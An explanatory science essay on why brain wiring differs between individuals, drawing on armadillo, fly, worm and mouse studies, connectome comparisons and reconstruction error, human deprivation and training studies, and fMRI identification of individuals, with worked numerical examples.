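The nine-banded armadillo always bears four genetically identical young, which develop from one fertilised egg and share a placenta. Science News' *50 years ago, armadillos hinted that DNA wasn’t destiny* recalls a 1968 report on 64 armadillos in which the quadruplets often differed despite sharing a genome and a womb.

In *The transcriptional legacy of developmental stochasticity*, Ballouz, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) measured gene expression in blood taken from 20 animals in five litters, three times over 18 months. They did not examine the animals' brains. Overall gene activity was almost the same in siblings (a correlation of about 0.99), so the team measured how much of each gene's activity came from each of its two copies. In the 12 females, the balance of activity between the two X chromosomes varied about as much as it would if roughly 25 cells had each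 randomly inactivated one of them.

Outside the sex chromosomes, an average of about 700 genes were strongly unbalanced. The imbalances lasted well enough that the researchers could later use them to identify an average of 2.2 of the four siblings in a litter, compared with one by guessing. The size of the imbalances suggests that chance set them when the blood-forming tissue had only a few hundred cells.

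Such imbalances could determine whether a genetic variant causes harm. Suppose one chromosome in a thousand carries a faulty copy of some gene. About one person in 500 then has a single faulty copy, and one in a million has two. If one in 2,000 of the people with a single faulty copy relied mostly on that copy by chance and fell ill, chance imbalances would cause as many cases as inheriting two faulty copies. Ballouz and colleagues' model suggests that chance imbalances may cause more cases than that for variants this rare, but they did not test this on patients.

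The armadillos show that chance events early in development can have lasting effects on a mammal's gene activity, but gene activity in blood is weak evidence of how a brain is wired. Leao and colleagues propose comparing the quadruplets' brains directly. As of 2024, they thought that how much mammalian brain circuits vary by chance, and how that variation affects behaviour, was poorly understood.

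### Error or bet-hedging

Some of this variation looks like error. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* describes a few oddities among more than 6,000 fly brains. One brain had two copies of a neuron that normally occurs once in each half of the brain. In another, an axon crossed to the wrong side but still reached the matching target area there.

*Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila* (Mellert, Williamson and colleagues, 2016) examined a more common irregularity. In one segment of the fly's nerve cord, a bundle of nerve fibres usually splits in two, but it did not split in 4–50% of cases, depending on the flies' genes and the temperature at which they grew up. The corresponding bundle in the segment in front split in all but one of 1,454 cases. Strains recently taken from the wild varied less than strains kept in laboratories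 for many years, as one would expect if natural selection removes such variation and laboratory life lets it build up. Strains in which one of the irregularities was common also had more flies that were slow to take off. This suggests that the irregularity is harmful, but a comparison of strains cannot prove that the wiring caused the delay, and other behaviours involving the wings seemed unaffected.

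Variation might also benefit a lineage through what biologists call bet-hedging. Suppose that in dry years a fly that walks straight leaves two surviving offspring on average and a fly that weaves leaves 0.4, and that in wet years the numbers are reversed. Over one dry year and one wet year, a lineage made up entirely of either type multiplies by 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, so it shrinks. A lineage that produces half of each multiplies by 1.2 every year, or 1.44 over the two. Random development would be a simple way for a single genome to produce this mixture.

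Genes influence how much animals vary, as they must for selection to favour variability. Leao and colleagues cite inbred strains of fly whose members consistently differ more from one another than those of other strains. *Asymmetric activity of NetrinB controls laterality of the Drosophila brain* (Lapraz, Boutres and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that a fly's brain can also develop a reliable asymmetry. It describes a small group of neurons whose axons end only on the right side in about 95% of flies. When the team disabled one of the netrin guidance cues, the wiring became symmetrical and the flies' long-term memory got worse.

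If walking straight were always an advantage, selection might have given the dorsal cluster neurons a fixed asymmetry too. They may remain variable because weaving is sometimes better, as bet-hedging requires, or because the width of a fly's path hardly affects its survival. The randomness may even be a by-product of competition through Notch, which is useful because it also spaces the axons out. *Mutual inhibition among postmitotic neurons regulates robustness of brain wiring in Drosophila* reports that blocking Notch signalling in these neurons sent too many axons to the medulla, where they bunched together.

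Churgin and colleagues raise bet-hedging as a possible explanation for why their flies' preferences vary. Testing it would require comparing how many descendants more and less variable strains leave as conditions change. Neither they nor Linneweber and colleagues set out to do this.

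## How experience and environment change wiring

Growth and chance produce the brain's initial wiring before birth, and activity keeps changing it for the rest of life.

### From a pulse to a change in wiring

Most excitatory synapses in the brain use the neurotransmitter glutamate, which acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors let in the current that pushes the receiving cell towards firing. A magnesium ion blocks the pore of each NMDA receptor and leaves only when the receiving cell is already active. Calcium therefore flows in through NMDA receptors only if both cells are active at nearly the same time. A large, brief rise in calcium leads the receiving cell to add AMPA receptors, which strengthens the synapse, while a small, prolonged rise leads it to remove some, which weakens the synapse.

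The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a synapse strengthens when the sending cell repeatedly helps to make the receiving cell fire. A simple formula in this spirit is:

Δw = α × x × (y − θ)

Here w is the strength of the synapse and Δw is the change in that strength. x and y are the firing rates of the sending and receiving cells, α sets the speed of learning, and θ (theta) is the firing rate above which the receiving cell counts as active.

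Suppose the sending cell fires 10 pulses a second, θ is 5 and α is 0.001. The receiving cell's firing rate, y, is 10 × w pulses a second from this synapse plus 3 from its other inputs. If w is 0.5, y is 8 and the synapse gains 0.001 × 10 × 3, or 0.03. In the next round, y is 8.3 and the gain is 0.033. If w is 0.1, y is only 4 and the synapse loses 0.01. Synapses gain strength when w is above 0.2 and lose it when w is below. If two synapses on otherwise identical cells start at 0.21 and 0.19, after 32 rounds the first has reached 0.41 and the second has fallen to zero. Feedback has made a tiny initial difference lasting, as it does with Notch in the fly.

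Under the formula, the first synapse would keep strengthening forever. To prevent this, Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro suggested in 1982 that θ should rise with the cell's average activity, so that strengthening becomes harder in a busy cell. The formula also leaves out the exact timing of pulses, as well as chemicals such as dopamine, which can affect whether a change lasts.

Changes in the strength of synapses can lead to changes in which neurons are connected. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny protrusions from a dendrite. A spine swells when its synapse strengthens and shrinks when the synapse weakens, and a shrunken spine may disappear. Dendrites also grow new spines, some of which form synapses with axons that previously had no synapse on that cell.

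Activity also affects myelin, the fatty insulation that certain glia wrap around axons. Myelin makes pulses travel faster. If a pulse travels ten centimetres, doubling its speed from 5 to 10 metres a second makes it arrive 10 milliseconds earlier. NMDA receptors respond to activity that nearly coincides, so such a shift can alter which synapses strengthen.

Chou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Mating-driven variability in olfactory local interneuron wiring*, studied how experience affects one identifiable neuron in the fly's smell system. They found 609 branching patterns among 2,764 examples of this neuron from a single strain. Some of this variation was already present in newly emerged flies, so chance in development probably contributed. But the neuron reached one glomerulus, which processes food odours, more often in mated females than in virgins. The team could examine each brain only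 once, so they compared groups of flies instead of tracking a neuron over time.

### Sensitive periods

The same experience can have very different effects at different ages. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed shut one eye in young kittens for about three months. When they opened it, hardly any neurons in the visual cortex responded to it, although the eye was healthy. Closing an adult cat's eye had no such effect. In the kittens, axons carrying signals from the closed eye had fired weakly, often when the receiving cell was quiet, so their synapses weakened and the open eye's axons took over those cells.

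A sensitive period is a stretch of development in which experience has an unusually strong effect. In the visual cortex, it begins as certain inhibitory neurons mature, and it ends partly because a mesh of molecules forms around some of them and limits further change. Other abilities have sensitive periods at other ages. In the formula, α is larger at some ages than at others, so anyone trying to work out Marta's wiring from her experiences would also need to know when she had them.

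### Forty mice in one enclosure

Experience differs even between animals that share their surroundings. Freund and colleagues (2013) studied this in 40 isogenic female mice that lived together for three months in one large enclosure with several levels, tubes and nesting boxes. Their paper, which Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd* reprints with notes, introduced a measure called roaming entropy. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went. Bogado Lopes, Senko and colleagues (2023), in *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, give the formula as

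RE = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log k

where k is the number of antennas and pⱼ is the probability of finding the mouse at antenna j. With four antennas, a mouse that never leaves one of them scores 0, a mouse that divides its time equally between two scores 0.5, and a mouse that divides it equally among all four scores 1. A mouse that runs about all night in one corner gets a low score.

Freund and colleagues added up each mouse's roaming scores over four periods of 24 days. The variance of these totals, a measure of how much the mice differed, was 22 times larger at the end than after the first period. Much of that growth comes from adding up the scores, because if every mouse had kept roaming as it did in the first period, its total would have quadrupled and the variance would have risen 16-fold. But in that case the mice that roamed most at first would also have had the fastest-growing totals, and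 early roaming did not reliably predict how fast a mouse's total grew. Many of the final differences therefore arose after the first period.

*Early-life environmental enrichment generates persistent individualized behavior in mice* (Zocher, Schilling and colleagues, 2020) gives clearer evidence that individual differences grew, because it did not depend on running totals. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in roaming came from stable differences between mice and how much from each mouse's own fluctuations. The stable share was indistinguishable from zero for the first six weeks, rose until the fourth month and then levelled off. The early estimate is uncertain because technical problems left only nine usable nights in those six weeks.

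In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) kept 40 genetically identical mice in an enriched enclosure and another 40 in standard cages of five for 105 days. The enriched mice varied more than those in standard cages in how they explored an arena and unfamiliar objects, in the thickness of their motor cortex, and in how many new neurons survived in the hippocampus. They did not vary more in body weight, brain weight, hippocampal volume or any measure of metabolism, so enrichment seems to have increased differences in some features of brain and behaviour but not in others.

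The team examined 28 traits without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the positive results could be due to chance. The result for new neurons is too strong to be a chance finding (p = 0.00004), but enriched mice also had more new neurons on average. Larger counts often vary more, so the higher average may explain some of the extra variation. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a variance 2.5 times as large, so it could easily have missed smaller effects. All the enriched mice lived in a single enclosure, so some of the results may reflect what happened in that group.

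New neurons alter the hippocampal network because each has to make connections. In Freund and colleagues' mice, total roaming correlated with the number of new neurons at 0.46, so it accounted for about 20% of the variation. With 40 mice, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 45%. The number of antenna contacts, which measures how much a mouse moved, had no significant correlation with new neurons. Bogado Lopes and colleagues also found 20% when they counted immature neurons in 38 mice. Zocher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 in about twice as many animals, or only 8% of the variation. Körholz and colleagues found no link between new neurons and any behaviour, but they measured behaviour in short tests and did not track the mice at home.

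Roaming might stimulate neuron growth, or mice with more new neurons might roam more widely. Kempermann (2022), in *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*, argues that new neurons must help make each hippocampus individual, because they adapt its network to the animal's experience. But he leaves open how much of the mice's divergence they cause. Researchers also disagree about whether the adult human hippocampus makes new neurons.

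Bogado Lopes and colleagues then looked for differences across the whole brain. They compared 15 mice that kept roaming widely with 15 whose roaming declined, and left out eight that fitted neither pattern. After the mice died, the team measured the volumes of 182 brain regions with MRI. The volumes of different regions tended to rise and fall together from mouse to mouse much more in the steady roamers than in the other group. The team calls this connectivity, but it is a correlation between region sizes across a group of animals. It does not trace axons and cannot be calculated for a single mouse. The result is weak evidence about wiring, and the team leaves open whether roaming caused the difference between the groups.

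### Foster care, training and deprivation in people

Because researchers cannot assign children to deprivation, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project instead assigned some children already living in institutions to foster care. Starting in 2001, its researchers recruited 136 young children from six Romanian institutions. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the children were 22 months old on average, and the researchers drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a foster family. Another 72 children who had never lived in an institution served as a comparison group.

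Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007), in *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, reported that at four and a half years the foster group had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for the children randomly assigned to stay in institutions. Because assignment was random, foster care is the likely cause of this gap of about half a standard deviation. The gap may understate the benefit, because *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* notes that the project allowed children in the second group to leave their institutions, and many did.

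Children who had never lived in an institution averaged 109. That much larger gap is weaker evidence of the effect of institutional care, because children who end up in institutions may already differ in their genes, their health at birth or their mothers' nutrition.

*The impact of out-of-home care on brain development* reports that both groups of children who had lived in institutions had less grey matter, which contains most of the brain's neurons and synapses, than children raised at home. White matter, which consists largely of axons and their myelin, showed signs of recovery in the foster group. This fits the idea that a better environment restores myelin, but the brain scans measured volume, which cannot show which connections changed.

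The project also offers some evidence for sensitive periods. *Timing of Intervention Affects Brain Electrical Activity in Children* reports that at age eight, children who had moved to foster care before age two had brain rhythms more like those of children raised at home than children who had moved later did. But the draw decided only which children got a foster family, not how old they were when they moved. Children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, so either the timing or the total length of deprivation could explain the result.

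In training studies, researchers scan the same people before and after they practise something. Erickson and colleagues (2011), in *Exercise training increases size of hippocampus and improves memory*, randomly assigned 120 older adults to a year of brisk walking or stretching. The hippocampus grew by about 2% in the walkers and shrank by about 1.4% in the stretching group. Random assignment supports a causal claim, though later trials have given mixed results. Draganski and colleagues (2004) had 12 people learn to juggle over three months and compared them with 12 who did not. Grey matter in areas that process moving objects increased by roughly 3% in the jugglers, then partly shrank back after they stopped. Practice probably caused the change, but the groups were small, and MRI cannot distinguish new synapses from changes in glia or blood vessels.

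Woollett and Maguire (2011) followed 79 people who were trying to memorise London's streets to qualify as taxi drivers. Three or four years later, the back of the hippocampus had gained grey matter in the 39 who qualified, but not in the 20 who returned for a scan after failing. The groups' scans had looked alike at the start. However, those who qualified had trained for more hours a week, and they may also have had brains that changed more readily.

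Correlational studies compare people who have already had different experiences. Mackes and colleagues (2020) found that young adults whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions had brains 8.6% smaller than those of British adoptees who had not suffered such deprivation. Each extra month in an institution was associated with a further reduction of about 0.3%. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* adds that the differences in brain structure partly explained the adoptees' lower IQs. The link with time in the institution makes deprivation a plausible cause, but the study design cannot rule out differences that existed before the children arrived.

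### How people shape their own environments

The taxi trainees were not a random sample of Londoners, because they had chosen the training and some of them stuck with it. Behavioural geneticists distinguish three ways in which people's genes and surroundings come to match. Suppose Marta learned to read a little earlier than other children. Her parents may have given her both genes that helped and a house full of books. Her reading may also have evoked a response from her teachers, who noticed it and gave her harder books. Later she could select her own surroundings by joining a chemistry club. Kendler and Baker (2007) reviewed twin and adoption studies of experiences such as stressful events, parenting and social support, and found that genetic differences accounted for about 27% of the variation in these experiences on average.

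A person can also start down such a path by accident. Manna, Brea and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is a fundamental source of individuality*, observed this in flies from 90 genetic backgrounds, with 64 isogenic flies from each. Each fly walked in a Y-shaped maze with one green arm and two blue ones. For half the flies, the green arm gave a mild shock. The task began at the same moment for all of them, so a fly that happened to be in the green arm got a shock at once, while the others got one only after a wrong turn. The starting arm soon stopped mattering for flies that received no shocks, but its effect on those that had to learn persisted through many of the next 50 decisions.

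Manna and colleagues then simulated the flies. Learning during the 20-minute task explained much less of the variation than genes or earlier life did, but only simulated flies that could learn reproduced how behaviour changed over time. Individual sensitivity to shock may also have contributed in a way that their tests could not detect.

In *Beyond nature, nurture, and chance*, Barde, Renner and colleagues (2025) gave 16 genetically identical mice two months of tasks that required finding the corner that dispensed sweetened water. The mice decided when and how often to try, and their success rates diverged. In simulations, mice whose successes encouraged further success diverged faster than mice that varied only at random. Barde and colleagues infer that individual agency is a cause in its own right, beyond genes, environment and chance. Their simulations support the more modest conclusion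 that reinforcement amplifies differences. Reinforcement needs some difference to start from, and in genetically identical mice with a shared home, that difference is likely to be an accident of growth or early experience.

People also differ genetically, so this process has more differences to amplify. *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality* (Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann, 2026) found that behaviour varied about three times as much among genetically diverse crickets as among highly inbred ones.

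A machine meant to reproduce typical human cognition might need only the rules of learning and a realistic range of experiences. Reproducing Marta's mind would take more, because a small early difference could lead the same rules to produce different wiring, and even a complete diary of her life would leave out most of the small events that mattered.

Learning can also make individuals more alike, as happened with Barde and colleagues' mice during some tasks. The researchers also cite an experiment by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of neuroscience laboratories, in which mice learned at different rates but performed similarly once they had reached a set standard. Marta and Rui had to pass the same licensing examination, which ensured that both could recognise a dangerous prescription, even if their brains had learned to do so differently.

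## How much complete wiring diagrams differ between individuals

Genes, chance and experience all affect the synapses between neurons, so synapse-level connectomes from two animals of the same species should differ. To measure the difference, researchers need complete maps of the same region in both animals and a way to match each neuron in one with its counterpart in the other. Matching is easy in the roundworm *C. elegans* because every worm grows nearly the same neurons in nearly the same places.

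### Eight worms with one genome

Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues (2021), in *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms (six larvae of different ages and two young adults). All the worms grew up at the same temperature and ate the same bacteria. Three people independently marked the synapses in each brain, and the team kept only the synapses that at least two people had marked.

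The neurons' fibres had largely taken their shapes and positions by hatching, and they kept touching the same neighbours as the worms grew. The number of synapses rose from about 1,300 to about 8,000, and the worms differed in which touching neurons formed them. Some connections were present in nearly every worm and kept their relative strength. Others grew or shrank consistently with age. The rest, which the team called variable, followed no consistent trend and were missing from some worms. In the adults, variable connections made up about 43% of all connections but contained only 16% of the synapses.

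Both figures can be true because variable connections are weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each in an adult, compared with 6.6 for stable connections. Out of every 100 connections, the 43 variable ones contain about 60 synapses, the 43 stable ones about 284, and the 14 that change with age about 50. The variable ones therefore have about 15% of the 394 synapses, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

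A variable connection, the kind counted in the 43%, may still be present in most worms. The more animals researchers compare, the fewer connections all of them will share. A connection that forms in 80% of worms will be present in both of two worms 64% of the time, but in all of eight worms only 17% of the time. The worms' different ages do not explain the result, because about half of the connections were variable when Witvliet and colleagues compared only adults, adding the worm from the original 1986 map.

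*Comparative connectomics of two distantly related nematode species* (Cook, Kalinski and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in ten maps of *C. elegans* and two of a predatory worm. The two species' ancestors split over 100 million years ago. Among adults, neurons often touched the same neighbours in every animal, but a given pair of neurons seldom had a synapse in every animal. Because individuals varied so much, the team counted a connection as a difference between the species only if every worm of one species had it and no worm of the other did.

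Even the placement of synapses along a shared stretch of fibre varies. In *Emergence of clustered synapses during the development of a nervous system*, Balshayi, Bokman and Zaslaver (2026) looked for pairs of neurons whose synapses cluster more than chance would predict. Adult worms shared only about 40% of these pairs. But such pairs are a minority of all connected pairs, so two worms would share fewer by chance, and the researchers regard the overlap as a sign of consistency.

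The eight worms had the same genome and nearly the same surroundings, so the differences between their wiring diagrams must come from chance, small differences in experience, or mistakes in the maps. Connections from motor neurons to muscles varied least. Connections from neurons that release neuromodulators such as dopamine varied most, perhaps because neuromodulators spread to many cells, so the exact position of a synapse matters less.

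### Counting connections and counting synapses

Suppose two animals each have four neurons, P, Q, R and S, with these numbers of synapses between them:

| Connection | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| P to Q | 30 | 26 |
| P to R | 20 | 24 |
| Q to S | 12 | 11 |
| Q to R | 2 | 0 |
| R to S | 1 | 0 |
| S to P | 1 | 0 |
| R to P | 0 | 2 |
| S to Q | 0 | 1 |

Animal A has six connections, and three of them are missing from animal B. A's wiring is 50% unique when counted by connections but only 6% unique when counted by synapses, because those three connections contain only four of A's 66 synapses.

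The 6% figure leaves out differences in the strength of connections that both animals have. A has 30 synapses from P to Q and B has 26, so four of A's have no counterpart. Adding these four and one from Q to S raises A's unique share to nine of 66 synapses, or 14%. Witvliet and colleagues' 16% is comparable to the 6% because it covers only the synapses in variable connections.

The answer also depends on which connections researchers discard. They often ignore very weak ones because many may be errors. If they dropped every connection with fewer than three synapses, A and B would have identical lists of connections. None of these counts is correct in general. The 50% figure matters most if a single synapse can change what an animal does, and hardly at all if only strong connections affect behaviour.

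### Three half-brains from two flies

In *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, Philipp Schlegel and colleagues compared the left and right sides of one female fly's brain with about half of another female's brain. They matched cell types and counted all the synapses from one type to another as a single connection. Of the types they matched, 59% have just one neuron on each side of the brain.

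The first fly's brain had 53% of the connections found in the second fly's half-brain. About 60% of the connections on one side of the first fly's brain also appeared on the other side, which is only slightly more. When the team measured each connection as a share of the receiving cells' total input, connections of a given strength were almost as likely to recur in another fly as on the other side of the same brain. Both sides of a brain have the same genome, so genetic differences between the two flies probably explain little of the mismatch.

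Strong connections were much more likely than weak ones to appear in both flies. A connection with a single synapse in the second fly had a 42% chance of appearing on a given side of the first fly's brain. Connections with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. They made up only 16% of all connections but contained about 79% of the synapses.

However, a connection can recur with a very different strength. Connections with 30 synapses in the second fly had 29 on average in the first, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13, and one in twenty had only one or two. Strong connections usually recur, but some did not. On the right side of the first fly's brain, a neuron that carries signals to the nerve cord received 34 synapses from one cell type, while its counterparts on the left side and in the second fly received none.

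These figures may understate how much flies differ, because they cover only the cells the team could match. In the first fly, the team could not reliably find about a third of the cell types that earlier researchers had proposed from the second. Cell numbers also differ, and the first fly's memory centre had about a third more neurons of its main type than the second's.

### Reconstruction error

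Weak connections would appear to differ between individuals even if every fly had identical wiring, because the maps are incomplete. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the connectome of a male fly. Software detected 312 million contacts, but only 40% join two neurons that people had checked. For the rest, at least one side belongs to a fragment that nobody has attached to a checked neuron.

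If a map captures each synapse with a probability of 40%, a connection with one synapse will appear in the map 40% of the time, while one with ten will appear over 99% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰). Two such maps of the same fly would show the same strong connections but differ in many of the weak ones.

Schlegel and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation in strength could come from error. They scaled up each observed synapse count to allow for the share missing from that part of the map. They then removed synapses at random from this estimated true count to imitate an incomplete map, and deleted and added others at the software's known error rates. They repeated this many times to find the range of counts that error alone would produce for each connection.

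On average, 65% of the observed variation between the two sides of the brain fell within the range expected from error. For the weakest connections, the share was close to 100%. The team gives the example of a connection with 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right, a difference that error could easily produce. They advise against drawing conclusions from differences of 30% or less.

The range was meant to contain 90% of the results that error alone would produce. Only 65% fell within it, which is the evidence for biological variation. The 65% is not the share of the variation caused by error, because real differences can also fall within the range. The evidence depends on the model including every important kind of error, and the model left out mistakes in tracing the neurons themselves.

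A more direct test is to map the same animal twice. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, examined the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. They had maps from four flies, plus alternative versions of three of those maps that differed in only one processing step. In one fly, the same 433 neurons had either 16,741 or 23,340 connections, depending on whether the researchers used a database's standard filter.

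To compare the versions, they measured how connection strength depended on the neurons' positions around the compass, on a scale from 0 (identical patterns) to 1 (no overlap). Different flies were 0.108 to 0.212 apart. Switching to another synapse-detection program for the same fly changed the result by 0.084 to 0.090, or about 80% of the distance between the two most similar flies. With three other distance measures, the effect of switching programs ranged from just over half the distance between the closest flies to slightly more than that distance.

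The test of detection software doesn't show that the flies were nearly identical, because it used one fly and one small circuit, and one of the two programs was older. But most of the maps of different flies also came from different laboratories and software, so the distances between flies include some error, and nobody can tell from these four maps how much of the distance is individuality.

Comparing individuals can also expose mistakes. In *Inter-individual stereotypy of the Platynereis larval visual connectome*, Randel, Shahidi and colleagues (2015) mapped the eye circuit of a second larva of a marine worm. The strengths of connections between groups of cells correlated at 0.62 with those in the first larva, and one neuron had the same lopsided wiring in both. The first map had covered only part of the body. Five cells that the team had classed as motor neurons now looked more like another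 type, whose fibres the first map had cut short. The team could have mistaken those cells for a feature of the species if it had mapped only one larva, or for a difference between individuals if both maps had been incomplete.

### A male fly and two females

Berg and colleagues compared the male fly's connectome with the two female brains to look for differences between the sexes. They had only one male to study, so to separate sex differences from ordinary differences between individuals, they compared the differences between flies with those between the left and right sides of each brain. If a connection has 40 and 44 synapses on the two sides of the male brain and 20 and 22 in a female, the difference between the flies is large compared with the difference between the sides. If the male has 54 and 30, his average is the same, but the difference between the flies is less convincing because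 his two sides differ so much.

Before applying the test, the team ignored connections with fewer than 8 synapses in the male or 11 in the female, which removed about four-fifths of them. The test still flagged 11% of the connections between cell types that looked the same in both sexes. When experts reviewed the 500 types flagged most often, they changed their view of fewer than five. Most of the apparent differences came from faulty tracing or inconsistent definitions of cell types. Comparing the two sides of a brain could not catch such errors, because a problem with a specimen or its processing often affects both sides. The team warns that comparing two raw connectomes directly is unlikely to reveal biological differences.

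An earlier map of the male's right visual centre lacked a neuron that the female had on both sides, which could have been mistaken for a sex difference. Berg and colleagues found the neuron on the male's left side, so its absence on the right was probably an accident of development.

This 2025 preprint estimated that 18% of neurons in the central part of the male brain and 8% in the female had wiring that differed between the sexes. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology gives 12% and 4% for the version published in September 2026. Both versions used the same flies, so the estimates must have fallen because the data processing or analysis changed. Both sexes share most cell types, which makes a general model of a fly's brain plausible. But a comparison of one male with two females cannot show how much males differ from one another.

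### The same muscle on both sides of a mouse

Comparisons in mammals have to use something smaller than a whole brain. In *The Interscutularis Muscle Connectome*, Lu, Tapia and colleagues (2009) studied a thin muscle that runs from the base of a mouse's ear to the middle of its skull. About 15 motor neurons control its roughly 200 fibres, and each fibre is normally controlled by just one neuron. The team traced every axon in six of these muscles from four mice whose motor neurons all glowed under the microscope.

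The team matched each neuron to its counterpart by the number of muscle fibres it controlled. Motor neurons switch on in a fixed order, from those with the weakest pull to those with the strongest, so a neuron's rank by fibre count indicates its job. In one mouse, the top-ranked neuron on the left controlled 37 fibres and the top-ranked neuron on the right controlled 28.

The researchers then counted the edits needed to turn one axon's branching pattern into another's. Left and right counterparts in the same mouse needed nine on average, while pairs of patterns generated at random by a computer needed 8.9. Knowing how a neuron branched on one side therefore didn't help predict how its counterpart branched, even though both neurons had the same genome and presumably much the same environment.

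Competition between axons during development is a likely cause of these differences. In a newborn mouse, several axons contact each muscle fibre, and all but one later withdraw. An axon's success at one fibre affects its success at others, so a small early accident can change much of the final wiring. All six muscles still had many neurons that controlled a few fibres and a few that controlled many, in similar proportions, and Lu and colleagues saw no appreciable difference in how the muscles worked.

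The comparison depends on neurons of the same rank being counterparts. If they are not, their branches would differ even if every neuron had a fixed pattern. Left and right axons of exactly the same size were no more alike, but size may not identify a neuron. The muscle is also outside the brain and has a much simpler layout than the cortex. Lu and colleagues suggest that competition may produce similar variety throughout the mammalian nervous system, but their experiment could not test this.

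### From worms and flies to the human cortex

None of these percentages can be applied to people. The worm figures depend on matching individual neurons between animals, and the fly figures on matching cell types with only a few neurons each. Most neurons in the human cortex have no identifiable counterpart in another person, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular connection in one person's cortex is missing from another's.

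Researchers could compare broader cell types instead, but this might hide most of the individuality. Suppose Marta and Rui each have a million neurons of type X and a million of type Y, and each X neuron connects to 100 Y neurons chosen at random. Both brains would have 100 million connections from X to Y, so their wiring would be the same when counted by type. But the connections between individual neurons would be entirely different, and if Marta's memories depended on which neurons connect to which, a comparison of types would miss them.

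There are no two complete human connectomes to compare. Most connections in the epilepsy patient's brain sample were weak. In flies, weak connections recur least often, but nobody can check whether the same is true in people. Chance and a lifetime of learning could make wiring vary more between people than between flies, but nobody has yet measured how much more.

The rates at which types of neurons connect might be enough to model typical human cognition, if those rates turn out to be similar in most people. Copying a particular person's mind would require a map of that person's own brain, accurate enough that two maps of it would differ much less than maps of two different people's brains. Researchers cannot yet rely on maps of the fly's compass circuit to be that accurate.

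## What brain scans and twin studies show about people

Researchers have scanned thousands of living brains, so they can compare people directly at the scale of brain regions. The scans differ enough from person to person to identify individuals, and scans of twins give a rough estimate of how much of the variation comes from genetic differences.

### Recognising a person from a scan

In 2015 a team led by Emily Finn of Yale University picked individuals out of a group by their functional connectivity. According to Scientific American's *"Brainprints" Pick Out an Individual from the Crowd*, the group consisted of 126 volunteers, all healthy young adults from the Human Connectome Project, an American effort to map the brain's wiring.

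Finn's team divided each brain into 268 regions and averaged the activity in each region at every moment of a scan. They correlated each region's activity with every other region's, which gave 35,778 functional links (268 × 267 / 2). The full list of links is the person's connectivity profile. To identify someone, the team took the profile from one scan, correlated it with every volunteer's profile from another day, and picked the volunteer whose profile matched best.

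In scans of people lying at rest, the profiles identified volunteers with 94% accuracy, as Scientific American's *“Brainprints” Can Identify an Individual out of a Crowd* reports, and the best result was 99%. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 54% and 87% when the comparison involved a scan of someone doing a task.

Such high accuracy might seem to mean that people's brains differ greatly. But the method only requires two scans of one person to be more alike than scans of two different people. Suppose Marta, Rui and a third pharmacist, Inês, each have a scan on Monday and another on Tuesday, and their profiles correlate like this:

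| Tuesday's scan | Marta, Monday | Rui, Monday | Inês, Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Rui | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Inês | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Each Tuesday scan matches the right person best, so the accuracy is 100%, even though scans from different people are nearly as similar as scans from the same person. The accuracy would still be 100% if the correlations between different people were all 0.1.

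A small gap can be enough to identify a person because a profile has thousands of links, so random errors largely cancel out while small consistent differences add up. Ribeiro, dos Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring the heritability of large-scale functional networks*, identified 380 people with 97.8% accuracy, and with over 80% accuracy using 500 links chosen at random. Byrge and Kennedy needed only a tiny subset of the most distinctive links for very high accuracy (*High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*). Accuracy also depends partly on how researchers process the scans and divide up the brain, according to *Using fingerprinting as a testbed for strategies to improve reproducibility*.

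Finn's article in The Conversation, *Brain activity is as unique and identifying as a fingerprint*, compares the profile to a fingerprint. The profile may have the same limit as a fingerprint, which can identify a hand but doesn't contain enough information to rebuild it. Many different arrangements of synapses could produce the same 35,778 numbers in a profile. Some of the individuality may not be neural, because differences in people's blood vessels also affect functional MRI.

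Everyone in Ribeiro and colleagues' sample had a twin who was also in it, so the 97.8% accuracy means that a person's second scan almost always matched their first better than their twin's scan did. When the team removed each person's own scans from the comparison, the best remaining match was the other twin 57.2% of the time for identical twins and 8.9% of the time for fraternal twins. With the pairs shuffled 1,000 times, accuracy never exceeded 1.6%. Identical twins' profiles are unusually alike, which suggests a genetic influence, but sharing a genome does not make the profiles the same.

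### Maps from hours of scanning

A typical functional scan lasts 10 or 15 minutes, which is too short for a precise picture of one brain. In precision mapping, researchers scan a few people for hours each. Software then assigns every point on the cortex to a network, a set of places whose activity tends to rise and fall together. The result is a map of where each network lies in that person's cortex.

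In *Precision functional mapping reveals less inter-individual variability*, Demeter, Feigelis and colleagues (2025) scanned 12 children aged 8 to 12 for 1.5 to 6 hours each and discarded the moments when a child's head moved. For most children, 45 to 50 minutes of good data gave functional links that correlated at 0.9 with those from a separate hour.

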